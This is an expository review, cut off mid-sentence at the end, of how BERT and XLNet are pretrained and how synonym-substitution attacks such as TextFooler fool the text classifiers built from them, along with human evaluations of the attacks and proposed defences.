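# How masked and autoregressive pretrained language models respond to adversarial text attacks

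## How BERT and XLNet are trained, and what a text attack is

BERT and XLNet are neural networks that process English text. Google researchers released BERT in October 2018, and a group from Carnegie Mellon University and Google released XLNet in June 2019. Both networks learn in two stages. They first train on billions of words of unlabelled text from books, encyclopedia articles and web pages. They then learn one particular task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, from a much smaller set of labelled examples. They differ mainly in the first stage, where BERT learns to restore words that the training program has hidden and XLNet learns to predict words one at a time in an order the program draws at random. OpenAI's text generators, the GPT models, also predict words one at a time, but strictly from left to right.

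Small edits to a text can fool classifiers made from any of these networks. If someone swaps a word for a near-synonym or mistypes a letter, a classifier may mark a review as unfavourable after correctly marking the original as favourable, although no human reader would change their mind. Edits of this kind are called adversarial attacks. Researchers have run many of them against BERT, XLNet and related models, and the results bear on whether the pretraining task makes a model easier or harder to fool. However, two models with different pretraining tasks usually differ in other ways too, such as how much text they learned from, how they split words and how large they are, and any of these could explain a difference under attack.

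### Tokens, attention and fine-tuning

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) shows "flightless" split into "flight" and "less". The network turns every token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Those layers follow the Transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is self-attention, which mixes information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector for every token in the text. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's new vector is the weighted sum of all the tokens' vectors. After twelve or twenty-four layers,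 the vector for "bank" carries a lot of information about whether the sentence concerns rivers or loans.

Designers can switch off part of this mixing. The survey *Transformers in Vision* (2021) explains that a network learning to predict the next item needs a mask that blocks attention to later items, because it could otherwise copy the answer. Self-attention also ignores order. Shuffling the tokens only shuffles the output vectors in the same way, so designers have to supply position information separately.

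The first stage is pretraining and the second is fine-tuning. During pretraining, an output layer called the pretraining head turns the final vectors into probabilities over the vocabulary. To build a classifier, developers usually replace this head. BERT's replacement is a single small matrix with a row for each label, applied to the final vector of a special classification token at the start of the text. Fine-tuning then adjusts this matrix and all the pretrained weights together. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU (Google's specialised processor), compared with four days of pretraining on several. The pretraining objective, meaning the quantity that training tries to maximise, therefore affects the finished classifier only through the pretrained weights, which fine-tuning also changes.

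### Left-to-right prediction and hidden words

A causal language model, such as GPT, predicts each token from the tokens before it. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, training maximises

$$\log p_\theta(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $x_{<t}$ for everything to the left of token $t$. This is the product rule of probability in logarithmic form, and it is exact: any distribution over texts breaks down this way. The price is that the vector from which the model predicts a token carries no information from the right.

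BERT is a masked language model, and its training examples come from a recipe with a bit of deliberate noise in it. The program picks 15% of the token positions at random. At 80% of the picked positions it puts a special mask token in place of the original, at 10% it puts a random token from the vocabulary, and at the remaining 10% it leaves the original alone. Devlin and colleagues illustrate this with "my dog is hairy". When the program picks "hairy", the network usually receives "my dog is" followed by the mask token, sometimes "my dog is apple", and sometimes the sentence as it stood. Its task is the same in all cases, namely to give "hairy" a high probability at the fourth position. With $\hat{x}$ for the corrupted text, and $m_t$ equal to 1 at the picked positions and 0 elsewhere, training maximises

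$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid \hat{x}).$$

The loss, called the cross-entropy, is the same sum with its sign reversed. Giving the right token a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and giving it a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Since $\hat{x}$ includes the words on both sides of a masked token, BERT learns to use both.

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) raises two objections to this recipe. The first is that the sum scores each hidden token independently given the visible text, as if knowing one hidden word were no help in predicting another. *MPNet* (2020), which aims to combine masked and permuted pretraining, repeats this criticism. The second objection is that training doesn't match use, because the mask token fills 12% of the positions in BERT's pretraining text but never appears in a real film review.

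Fine-tuning seems to repair most of the damage from the mismatch, at least for accuracy on unaltered text. Devlin and colleagues had already tried six versions of the corruption recipe and fine-tuned each resulting model on MNLI, a benchmark on which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.4%, and a version that always used the mask token scored 84.3%, against 84.2% for the standard mixture. The mismatch did lower the score when they used the pretrained vectors without fine-tuning to find names in text. There, the version that always used the mask token scored 94.0, against 94.9 for the standard mixture.

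The random tokens are the one part of BERT's pretraining that resembles an attack. They make up only 1.5% of all tokens, but Devlin and colleagues argue that because the network isn't told which tokens are wrong, it must keep a context-based representation of every token. This training might help against an attacker who swaps words. It could equally do nothing, since an attacker chooses a plausible synonym, while the training program puts "apple" after "my dog is". XLNet gets no such training because its pretraining text contains no corrupted words.

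### XLNet's random prediction orders

Yang and colleagues wanted context from both sides without hidden words. They kept the product rule and gave up the fixed direction. A text of $T$ tokens allows $T!$ different orders of prediction, or factorization orders (24 for a text of four tokens), and the product rule holds for each of them. XLNet draws an order $z$ at random from the set $\mathcal{Z}_T$ of all orders and predicts the tokens in that order. Its objective, which makes it a permutation language model, is the expected log-likelihood over orders:

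$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{Z}_T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(x_{z_t}\mid x_{z_{<t}}\big)\right].$$

Here $z_t$ is the $t$-th position in the order, and $x_{z_{<t}}$ are the tokens at earlier positions in the order. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, works through an example with five tokens, numbered 0 to 4, and the order 0, 4, 2, 1, 3. When the model predicts token 3, it has all four other tokens as context, including those immediately to the left and right, much as BERT would if only token 3 were masked. In another order, token 3 might come first and have no context. The model uses the same weights for every order, so over many sampled orders it learns to use context from every other position.

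XLNet shuffles only the order in which it predicts words, and each word keeps its position in the sentence. Given "dog bites man" and the order 3, 1, 2, the model first predicts the third word, then the first word given that "man" is third, then the second word given the other two. *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing* (2020), a survey, makes the same point. Yang and colleagues explain that words must keep their positions because the model will see only text in its natural order during fine-tuning. XLNet is therefore not trained on scrambled text, so such training can't be a reason to expect it to cope well with scrambled text.

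### Two-stream attention

A standard Transformer cannot carry out this plan. Suppose the order begins with "is", "a", "city", leaving the first two positions in the sentence. Either position could come next, depending on the order. The Transformer would predict from a vector summarising "is a city", which is the same in both cases, so it would give identical probabilities for the first word and the second, although the right answers differ.

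The prediction has to depend on the target's position, then, and must not depend on the target's identity. Yet once the model has moved on, later predictions need the identity as well. One vector per token cannot meet both requirements, and Yang and colleagues give each token two:

- The content vector $h$ encodes the token itself together with the tokens that precede it in the factorization order. It starts out as the token's ordinary embedding.
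- The query vector $g$ encodes the target's position and the preceding tokens, and has no access to the token itself. It starts out as a single learned vector $w$, the same at every position.

Each layer $m$ updates both with shared weights. In the notation below, Q marks where the query comes from, and KV marks the vectors that attention can draw on:

$$g_{z_t}^{(m)}\leftarrow \mathrm{Attention}\big(Q=g_{z_t}^{(m-1)},\;KV=h_{z_{<t}}^{(m-1)}\big)$$

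$$h_{z_t}^{(m)}\leftarrow \mathrm{Attention}\big(Q=h_{z_t}^{(m-1)},\;KV=h_{z_{\le t}}^{(m-1)}\big)$$

The two streams differ in what they can attend to only by the sign in the subscript of the last $h$. The query stream uses content vectors from strictly before $t$, so the target isn't available for its own prediction. The content stream also uses the vector at $t$, so the target can be context for later predictions. The final layer's query vectors produce the predictions. They aren't needed after pretraining, so fine-tuning drops them and keeps the content stream, which then works as a normal Transformer.

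### Partial prediction and relative positions

Training on the full objective converged slowly, partly because the first tokens in any order have almost no context. Yang and colleagues therefore predict only the last tokens of each order, about one in $K$, with $K=6$ for the large model. Their published training command sets 85 predictions per 512-token sequence, or 17%, close to BERT's 15%. Both models use the remaining tokens as context, but XLNet's context contains no mask tokens and grows with each prediction. XLNet also picks its targets in runs of one to five neighbouring tokens.

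XLNet's architecture also differs from BERT's. It takes a memory of the previous stretch of text and relative position encoding from Transformer-XL, an earlier left-to-right model for long texts. BERT adds a learned vector for absolute position to each token, whereas XLNet's attention weights depend on the distance between tokens. Yang and colleagues found three attention patterns in XLNet that BERT lacks, including one in which each token attends to others at regular intervals from it. They attribute the patterns to relative encoding and conjecture that the patterns improve XLNet's accuracy. Because position encodings govern how a model represents word order, they could also explain any difference in how the models react to rearranged words.

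### "New York is a city" under both objectives

Yang and colleagues compare the two objectives on a five-word sentence. Both models have to predict "New" and "York" from "is a city", and XLNet has drawn the order "is", "a", "city", "New", "York". With $c$ for the three visible words, the objectives become

$$J_{\text{BERT}}=\log p(\text{New}\mid c)+\log p(\text{York}\mid c),$$

$$J_{\text{XLNet}}=\log p(\text{New}\mid c)+\log p(\text{York}\mid c,\text{New}).$$

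Suppose that in the training text only two names ever precede "is a city", New York and Los Angeles, each half of the time. At best, BERT gives "New" and "Los" one half each in the first gap, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each in the second. Multiplying these gives New York a probability of one quarter, and New Angeles, which never appears in the text, also gets one quarter. XLNet gives "New" one half and then, with "New" in the context, gives "York" a probability of 1, so New York gets the correct probability of one half.

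A left-to-right model learns to predict "York" from "New" but never "New" from "York". XLNet learns both, because either word can come first in the random order in which it predicts words.

The example is fair but slightly overstates XLNet's advantage. BERT misses the link between "New" and "York" only when the program picks both words as targets. At a rate of 15%, "New" stays visible in roughly 85% of the cases in which "York" is a target, and BERT then learns the link. Yang and colleagues claim only that XLNet learns more such dependencies from the same targets, which is correct. Learning more of them may not make a model harder to fool, because a classifier that relies on tight links between neighbouring words might either spot a clumsy substitution or be misled by one.

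### Which way the finished classifier reads

Once fine-tuned, XLNet no longer uses a factorization order and attends to the whole text from every position, as BERT does. People often group XLNet with GPT because both are autoregressive, meaning they predict one token at a time from those already covered, but this grouping is misleading for classifiers. In the Hugging Face library, which most researchers use to run these models, XLNet's attention is two-way by default. According to its documentation, users who want to generate text step by step need to supply a special mask.

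GPT-type models keep their left-only attention during fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues did the same with a left-to-right version of BERT-Base, pretrained on BERT's data, because removing the restriction created a mismatch with pretraining and lowered the scores. They compared this version with a masked model trained on the same data, and neither model had a second training task. The left-to-right version scored 77.5% on a paraphrase test and 82.1% on MNLI, while the masked model scored 86.5% and 83.9%. On SST-2, where models label film-review sentences as positive or negative, the left-to-right version was only half a point lower (92.1% against 92.6%).

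The direction of reading also determines how far an attacker's edit can spread. In Yang and colleagues' example, "Thom Yorke is the singer of Radiohead", a left-to-right model produces the same vectors for "Thom Yorke" whatever the last word is, so altering "Radiohead" can change only the vectors from that point on. In BERT and fine-tuned XLNet, the edit can change every vector in the sentence, but a later word can also help the network interpret a damaged earlier one. It is not obvious which effect should be stronger. The models also classify text from different positions. BERT uses the classification token at the front, while XLNet uses the final vector at the end of the text, according to the instructions that Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) published with its code.

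### What else differs between the released models

When XLNet was released, it beat BERT on 20 tasks, but it had also been trained on far more text. To separate the effect of the extra text from that of the model, Yang and colleagues trained a second large XLNet on only BERT's two corpora, with almost the same settings. It kept some advantage over the best of three BERT variants, scoring 88.4% against 87.3% on MNLI and 94.4% against 94.0% on SST-2.

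Part of that advantage comes from the network rather than the objective. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model with BERT's objective on the Transformer-XL design. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test scored by overlap with the right answer, BERT-Base reached 76.3, this hybrid 79.6 and XLNet-Base 81.0, so about two thirds of the gain came without changing the objective. On MNLI the split was more even (84.3, 84.9 and 85.6).

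The strongest challenge came from RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), a version of BERT retrained at Facebook AI and the University of Washington. It kept the masked objective but used larger batches and more text, chose new masks each time a text was repeated, and dropped BERT's second training task, judging whether one passage followed another. Trained on roughly the same data as BERT, RoBERTa reached 89.0% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 86.6% for BERT-Large. With ten times the text and longer training, it reached 90.2%, above XLNet-Large's 89.8%. Liu and colleagues concluded that their results raise questions about how much training objectives matter compared with "more mundane details like dataset size and training time". Yang and colleagues responded by retraining XLNet with RoBERTa's settings and reached 90.8%.

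On MNLI, changing the training recipe while keeping the same objective shifts accuracy by 3.6 points, while changing both the objective and the network design, as XLNet does, shifts it by about 1 point. These accuracies are for clean text, and robustness may not follow the same pattern. Still, they show that attributing any difference between downloaded models to the objective can be badly misleading. The table lists how the models differ, using figures from Devlin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues.

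| | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words (16GB) | The same two plus news, web pages and stories (over 160GB) | The same two plus news and web pages, 32.9 billion subword pieces |
| Training sequences, large model (batch size times steps) | 256 million | About 4 billion | About 1 billion in the 2019 release |
| Tokenizer | WordPiece, 30,000 tokens | Byte-level byte-pair encoding, 50,000 tokens | SentencePiece, 32,000 tokens |
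| Letter case | Lower-cased and case-preserving versions | Preserved | Preserved |
| Size | Base 110 million weights, Large 340 million | Large 355 million | Base and Large with BERT's layer counts and widths |
| Position information | Absolute | Absolute | Relative |
| Next-sentence task | Yes | No | No |

The first row counts BERT's training text in words (3.3 billion) and XLNet's in the fragments that its tokenizer produces (32.9 billion). BERT's two corpora come to 3.87 billion of those fragments, so XLNet had about eight and a half times as much text. Sources disagree on the size of XLNet's training data in gigabytes. Liu and colleagues give 126GB, while the components in the current XLNet paper add up to 158GB. Hugging Face's *XLNet (large-sized model)*, a description page that the company's staff wrote because XLNet's developers had not, lists only the two BERT corpora. The XLNet paper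 is the better authority on which corpora were used.

The small model in the XLNet paper was trained on BERT's corpora, but the public XLNet-Base was trained on the full collection, according to the notes that Yang and colleagues published with the code. The public model scores 94.7% on SST-2, against 93.4% for the one in the paper. An experiment that compares the public BERT-Base with the public XLNet-Base therefore compares models with very different training data. The public XLNet-Large also appears to predate the retraining with RoBERTa's settings, because the notes list its MNLI accuracy as 89.8% and their training command uses batches of 2,048 sequences, whereas the current paper reports 8,192.

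Tokenizers matter most when an attacker edits letters. A misspelling usually turns one familiar token into several fragments, and the vocabulary determines which ones. RoBERTa's tokenizer builds its vocabulary from bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so it can encode any string without falling back on an "unknown" token. Liu and colleagues saw only slight differences on clean text when they changed the tokenizer, and if anything the byte-level one did a little worse. XLNet and RoBERTa can react to a change in capitalization, but a lower-cased BERT cannot because its tokenizer converts all text to lower case.

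### What counts as a text attack

An adversarial example is a text altered so that a model makes a mistake, although a reader would still give it the original label. The model under attack is called the victim model. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library with 16 published attacks, builds every attack from four components. The goal function defines success, for instance a wrong label. The transformation proposes edits, such as synonyms for a word. The constraints rule out edits that change the text too much, and the search method determines which edits to try and in what order. Two attacks with the same synonyms but different constraints can give very different results, so researchers comparing models have to hold all four components fixed.

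Attacks use constraints in place of human judgment. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) discusses constraints on meaning and grammar, and shows that preserving meaning is not always enough. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. With film reviews, the usual problem is that a supposed synonym changes the meaning, so the model's new label is correct. Many attacks measure similarity with another neural network and reject edits that score below a threshold. Asking people would apply the definition directly, but *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) points out that this is expensive and hard to replicate.

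Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the victim's weights or gradients, and the gradients indicate which words most affect the output. A black-box attack uses only the victim's outputs. These often include the probability of each label, which lets the attacker measure how far each trial edit moves the model towards an error. *TextDecepter* (2020) describes an attack for the harder setting in which the victim returns only a label. An attacker with no access to the victim can still prepare examples against another model, and if those examples also fool the victim, the attack transfers. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, while an untargeted one accepts any wrong label, so the two are the same when there are only two labels.

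### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that it still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into errors. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 texts right, and 18 after the attack. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its accuracy under attack is 18%. The attack has overturned 72 of 90 correct answers, so its success rate is

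$$\frac{90-18}{90}=80\%.$$

The success rate excludes the ten texts that the model got wrong at the start, while accuracy under attack counts them as errors. This difference matters when comparing a stronger model with a weaker one. If a stronger model starts with 95 correct texts and ends with 19, the attack's success rate is still 80%, but the model's accuracy under attack is slightly higher. The higher accuracy reflects the model's better performance on the task, not greater resistance to the attack.

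Published definitions of success rate vary, so the same experiment can yield several values. *TextDecepter* subtracts accuracy after the attack from accuracy before it, which gives 72 in the example. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) counts an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the original text correctly. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the success rate, so a success rate of 80% gives an adversarial accuracy of 20, while accuracy under attack is 18. Gaps of that size are small compared with the effect of most attacks, but as large as some differences between models.

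Papers usually report the average number of queries per text, meaning how many times the attacker runs the victim model. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* notes that a lower query limit makes any model look more robust, and that the field had no agreed protocol for testing text classifiers. Most papers also report the share of words the attack replaced, since a model is more robust if fooling it requires changing a third of the text rather than a single word.

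Attacks are slow, so researchers often run them on only part of the test set, which also adds some noise to the results. *GenFighter* (2024), a study of defences, measures clean accuracy on the full set and everything else on 1,000 random texts, as several other studies do. When accuracy under attack is 18%, a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two models could easily be chance.

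## TextFooler against BERT: replacing words with synonyms

TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, one at a time, until a classifier changes its answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced it less than a year after BERT's release, when hardly anyone had attacked BERT on text classification. It is a black-box attack that relies on the probabilities the classifier returns with its label.

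### Rank, then replace

The attack starts by finding out which words the victim relies on. Let $X$ be a text that the victim correctly labels $Y$, and let $F_Y(X)$ be the probability it gives to that label. TextFooler deletes one word $w_i$, queries the victim on the shortened text $X_{\setminus w_i}$, and repeats this for every word. If the label stays the same, the importance of the word is the drop in probability:

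$$I_{w_i}=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}).$$

If the deletion changes the label to some other label $\bar Y$, the attack adds the amount by which the new label has gained:

$$I_{w_i}=\big(F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big)+\big(F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w_i})-F_{\bar Y}(X)\big).$$

TextFooler then sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", since replacing those would wreck the grammar. It works down the list, and for each word it does the following:

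1. It collects up to 50 nearest neighbours from a table of word vectors. Researchers had adjusted these vectors to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart, a process called counter-fitting. A neighbour must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word (1 means that two vectors point the same way).
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the new version with the old using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a single vector. Candidates that score below a threshold drop out.
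4. It queries the victim on the survivors. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler takes the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and moves on to the next word.

The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step and never undoes one. If it reaches the end of the list without changing the label, the attack fails.

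### A worked example with invented numbers

A classifier might label the review "a slow but moving film" favourable with probability 0.90. The probabilities, similarity scores and candidate words in this example are invented.

Deleting "moving" cuts the probability to 0.30 and changes the label, so the word scores (0.90 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.10) = 1.20. Deleting "film" lowers the probability to 0.85, so that word scores 0.05. Deleting "slow" raises it to 0.95, for a score of −0.05. TextFooler filters out the stop words "a" and "but", so the order of attack is "moving", "film", "slow".

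The candidates from the word vectors to replace "moving" are "touching", "poignant", "stirring", "shifting" and "relocation". The part-of-speech check removes "relocation" and the sentence similarity check removes "shifting". The victim model's probability for the original label is 0.74 with "touching", 0.61 with "poignant" and 0.68 with "stirring". All are still above one half, so TextFooler keeps "poignant", which gives the lowest probability, and then tries to replace "film". The probability is 0.57 with "movie", 0.47 with "footage" and 0.44 with "cinema". Both "footage" and "cinema" change the label, and TextFooler chooses "cinema" because it has the higher sentence similarity (0.93 against 0.90). The final text is "a slow but poignant cinema".

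The attack took twelve queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and six for the candidates. Most readers would still call the review favourable, though few people would word it that way.

### BERT and two older networks

Jin and colleagues attacked the lower-cased BERT-Base, a convolutional network, and a recurrent network (an LSTM). The convolutional network detects informative patterns in windows of three to five words, while the LSTM reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. Both are older kinds of network than BERT, and they started from pretrained word vectors but had no other pretraining. Each attack used 1,000 random test texts. The table below gives accuracy before and after the attack, the share of words changed, and the average number of queries.

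| Test set and average length | BERT | Convolutional | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, film-review sentences, 20 words | 86.0 → 11.5%; 16.7%; 166 | 78.0 → 2.8%; 14.3%; 123 | 80.7 → 3.1%; 14.9%; 126 |
| IMDB, full film reviews, 215 words | 90.9 → 13.6%; 6.1%; 1,134 | 89.2 → 0.0%; 3.5%; 524 | 89.8 → 0.3%; 5.1%; 666 |
| Yelp, business reviews, 152 words | 97.0 → 6.6%; 13.9%; 827 | 93.8 → 1.1%; 8.3%; 487 | 96.0 → 2.1%; 10.6%; 629 |
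| AG News, news topics, 43 words | 94.2 → 12.5%; 22.0%; 357 | 91.5 → 1.5%; 15.2%; 228 | 91.3 → 3.8%; 18.6%; 273 |
| Fake news detection, 885 words | 97.8 → 19.3%; 11.7%; 4,403 | 96.7 → 15.9%; 11.0%; 3,367 | 94.0 → 16.4%; 10.1%; 3,343 |

BERT did badly on every dataset, but it was harder to fool than the older networks. Its higher clean accuracy doesn't explain this, because on MR the attack overturned 87% of BERT's correct answers, compared with 96% for each of the two older networks, and had to change more words. The fake-news figures are high for every model because the attack was less able to make fake articles look real, though it easily made real ones look fake.

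BERT's advantage disappeared on entailment tasks such as MNLI. On SNLI, an entailment test built from image captions, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%, with 18.5% of words changed and 60 queries. Among older entailment models, InferSent fell from 84.3% to 3.5% and ESIM from 86.5% to 5.1%. With 1,000 texts per test, the gaps between the models after the attack on SNLI are close to what chance would produce. On the matched part of MNLI, which has the same genres as the training data, BERT fell from 85.1% to 9.6% (15.2% of words, 78 queries), InferSent from 70.9% to 6.7% and ESIM from 77.6% to 7.7%. On the mismatched part, which has other genres, BERT fell from 82.1% to 8.3% (14.6% of words, 86 queries).

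The attack's success depends mostly on the ranking step, which selects the words to replace. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random and changed the same share of them, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR, 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI. The sentence-similarity check barely limited the attack. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB. This is a bit worrying, because the check was supposed to guarantee that the altered text kept its meaning.

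Adversarial examples made for one model were much less effective against another. On IMDB, BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the examples made for the convolutional network and 87.9% of those made for the recurrent one. The examples transferred better on SNLI, where BERT's accuracy on those made for the other two models was 67.7% and 59.3%.

### Do the replacements keep the meaning?

Jin and colleagues had two native speakers judge each of 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered SNLI examples. Their labels for the original and altered texts agreed in 92% of the film cases and 85% of the SNLI cases. On a scale where 1 means similar, 0.5 ambiguous and 0 dissimilar, the altered texts scored 0.91 and 0.86, respectively. Only the SNLI results concern BERT, because the film-review sentences came from the attack on the recurrent network. The study also lists some failures, including one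 in which "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money".

Other researchers asked more specific questions about TextFooler's examples and got less favorable results. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, people rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". One changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Judges shown a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

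*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gave the most critical assessment. It examined TextFooler and three other attacks. One of the three takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and the other two, BERT-Attack and BAE, take suggestions from a masked language model. For each attack, crowd workers rated 100 replacements as bare word pairs and another 100 with eleven words of context, on a scale from 1 to 7. TextFooler scored best, but only 24% of its replacements in context had an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved).

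That 24% is a figure for single words, and an attack usually changes several. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement in it is valid. With $p(i)$ for the share of attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ for the share of valid replacements, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

A TextFooler attack that changes one word preserves meaning with probability 0.24. The probability falls to 0.058 for two words and 0.014 for three. Averaged over the collected attacks, it is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for the WordNet attack, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. The headline figure that 96% to 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning comes from these averages.

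The formula assumes that the replacements within a text are good or bad independently of one another. Hauser and colleagues know this is false, and argue that the estimate is if anything too high, partly because people judge a sentence with several changes more severely. But the estimate could also be too low. If good replacements cluster, so that some texts have good synonyms throughout and others have none, more attacks are valid than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where each text's replacements are either all good or all bad, the valid share for TextFooler would be nearer 24% than 4%, and most attacks would still fail the test.

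The difference between keeping a text's meaning and keeping its label matters more. An adversarial example only has to keep its label, and it can do that while losing some of its meaning. "A slow but poignant cinema" would probably fail with Hauser's raters, but it is still a favourable review. So the 96% to 99% doesn't measure how often BERT's new answer was right. Jin's label check suggests it was right much less often, perhaps 15% of the time on SNLI, though the check used few texts and few judges.

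TextFooler's filters may let through so many poor substitutions because few of the candidate words are synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense that the sentence required, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. Nearly all the rest had no relation to the original word that WordNet recognises. WordNet's criteria are strict, and nobody rated the remaining words by hand, but these limitations probably don't explain such a large proportion.

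The sentence encoder then fails to filter out substitutions that change the meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a text with their antonyms, and the similarity scores followed almost the same curve as with true synonyms. Even substituting random common words left the score at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The score from this kind of encoder mostly reflects the fact that the two texts share nearly all their words.

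*Elephant in the Room* (2020), which compared three attacks, reported more favourable human ratings for TextFooler. Raters generally preferred its examples and, in one setting, found them slightly more fluent than the originals. But the largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), showed 378 people over 3,000 texts from three datasets, with altered versions from nine attacks, and the participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer.

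### What survives of the original claim

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* reran TextFooler with stricter filters. It required a word similarity of at least 0.90 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, thresholds taken from human judgments, and added a grammar checker. People now agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning. The attack's success rate against BERT dropped from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR, from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. It also dropped from about 95% to 7.2% on SNLI and from about 95% to 14.8% on MNLI.

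Hauser and colleagues found that much of the original success came from one detail in the code. TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version with the previous version, not with the original text. Each step can therefore look harmless while the text drifts a long way. When they made the check refer to the original and left the threshold alone, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the word threshold to 0.80 and the sentence threshold to 0.90 brought it down to 7.5% and 11.1%. (They list TextFooler's usual word threshold as 0.5, where Jin and colleagues' text has 0.7, so not every published run of the attack used the same limit.)

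They also tried to defend BERT without tightening the constraints on the attack. The first part of the defence augments the training data. During fine-tuning, the program finds the most influential words in each text, swaps them for random neighbours from the same word vectors, and trains BERT on both versions. This cut TextFooler's success rate to 52.4% on AG News and 29.8% on Yelp. In the second part, when the classifier is in use, the program makes eight copies of the incoming text, randomly swaps 40% of the words in each (stop words excepted), adds up BERT's outputs for the copies, and picks the label with the highest total. With both parts, TextFooler's success rate was 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

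These last figures overstate the strength of the defence. TextFooler searched for its examples against BERT alone, and only the finished examples went through the eight-copy vote. A real attacker would query the whole system, including the vote, and look for texts that fool it. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and guess that such an attack would still be difficult, but they didn't run it. Their success rates below 5% for the WordNet attack and BERT-Attack also depend on an extra word-similarity limit, which alone cut the WordNet attack's success rate from 65.0% to 16.4% on AG News.

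The augmentation result still suggests why the attack works. In AG News, the words TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the fine-tuning data, while their replacements appeared a median of 18 times. In Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. BERT often failed on words it had hardly seen during fine-tuning, which is a weakness but not quite a failure to understand synonyms.

It's less clear that training on TextFooler's own output helps. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with these examples, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* repeated the experiment with five random seeds and found no significant change.

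TextFooler showed that a black-box attacker can find texts that pass common automatic filters and defeat BERT nearly every time. This doesn't mean that BERT fails on nearly every fair paraphrase, since its failure rate under strict limits is about one in ten. The true rate could be somewhat higher because, as Hauser and colleagues point out, strict thresholds also reject good replacements. Some of the remaining failures are clearly errors by BERT. In a review that begins "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing only "film" to "films" changed BERT's answer from negative to positive.

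These stricter results cover only BERT, so it is unknown whether BERT would keep its lead over the convolutional and recurrent networks if the attacker could use only fair paraphrases. The lead in the table above may partly reflect how well each network handles odd words.

### Close to almost every text, and still rare

A successful attack shows that at least one altered version of a text fools the model, but gives little indication of how many do. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), a different team from XLNet's, try to measure this in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They define a region around each text containing every version an attacker can produce by replacing up to a quarter of the words, with at most five candidate substitutes per position.

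They first searched each region with their own attack, which keeps several promising versions at each step, while TextFooler keeps only one. On IMDB, their attack found an adversarial example for BERT in 89.9% of 1,000 regions, changing only 4.5 words on average. TextFooler succeeded in 71.4% with the same candidates.

Then they dropped the search and drew 5,000 versions at random from each region. The quantity they wanted was the share of the region that the model still classifies correctly:

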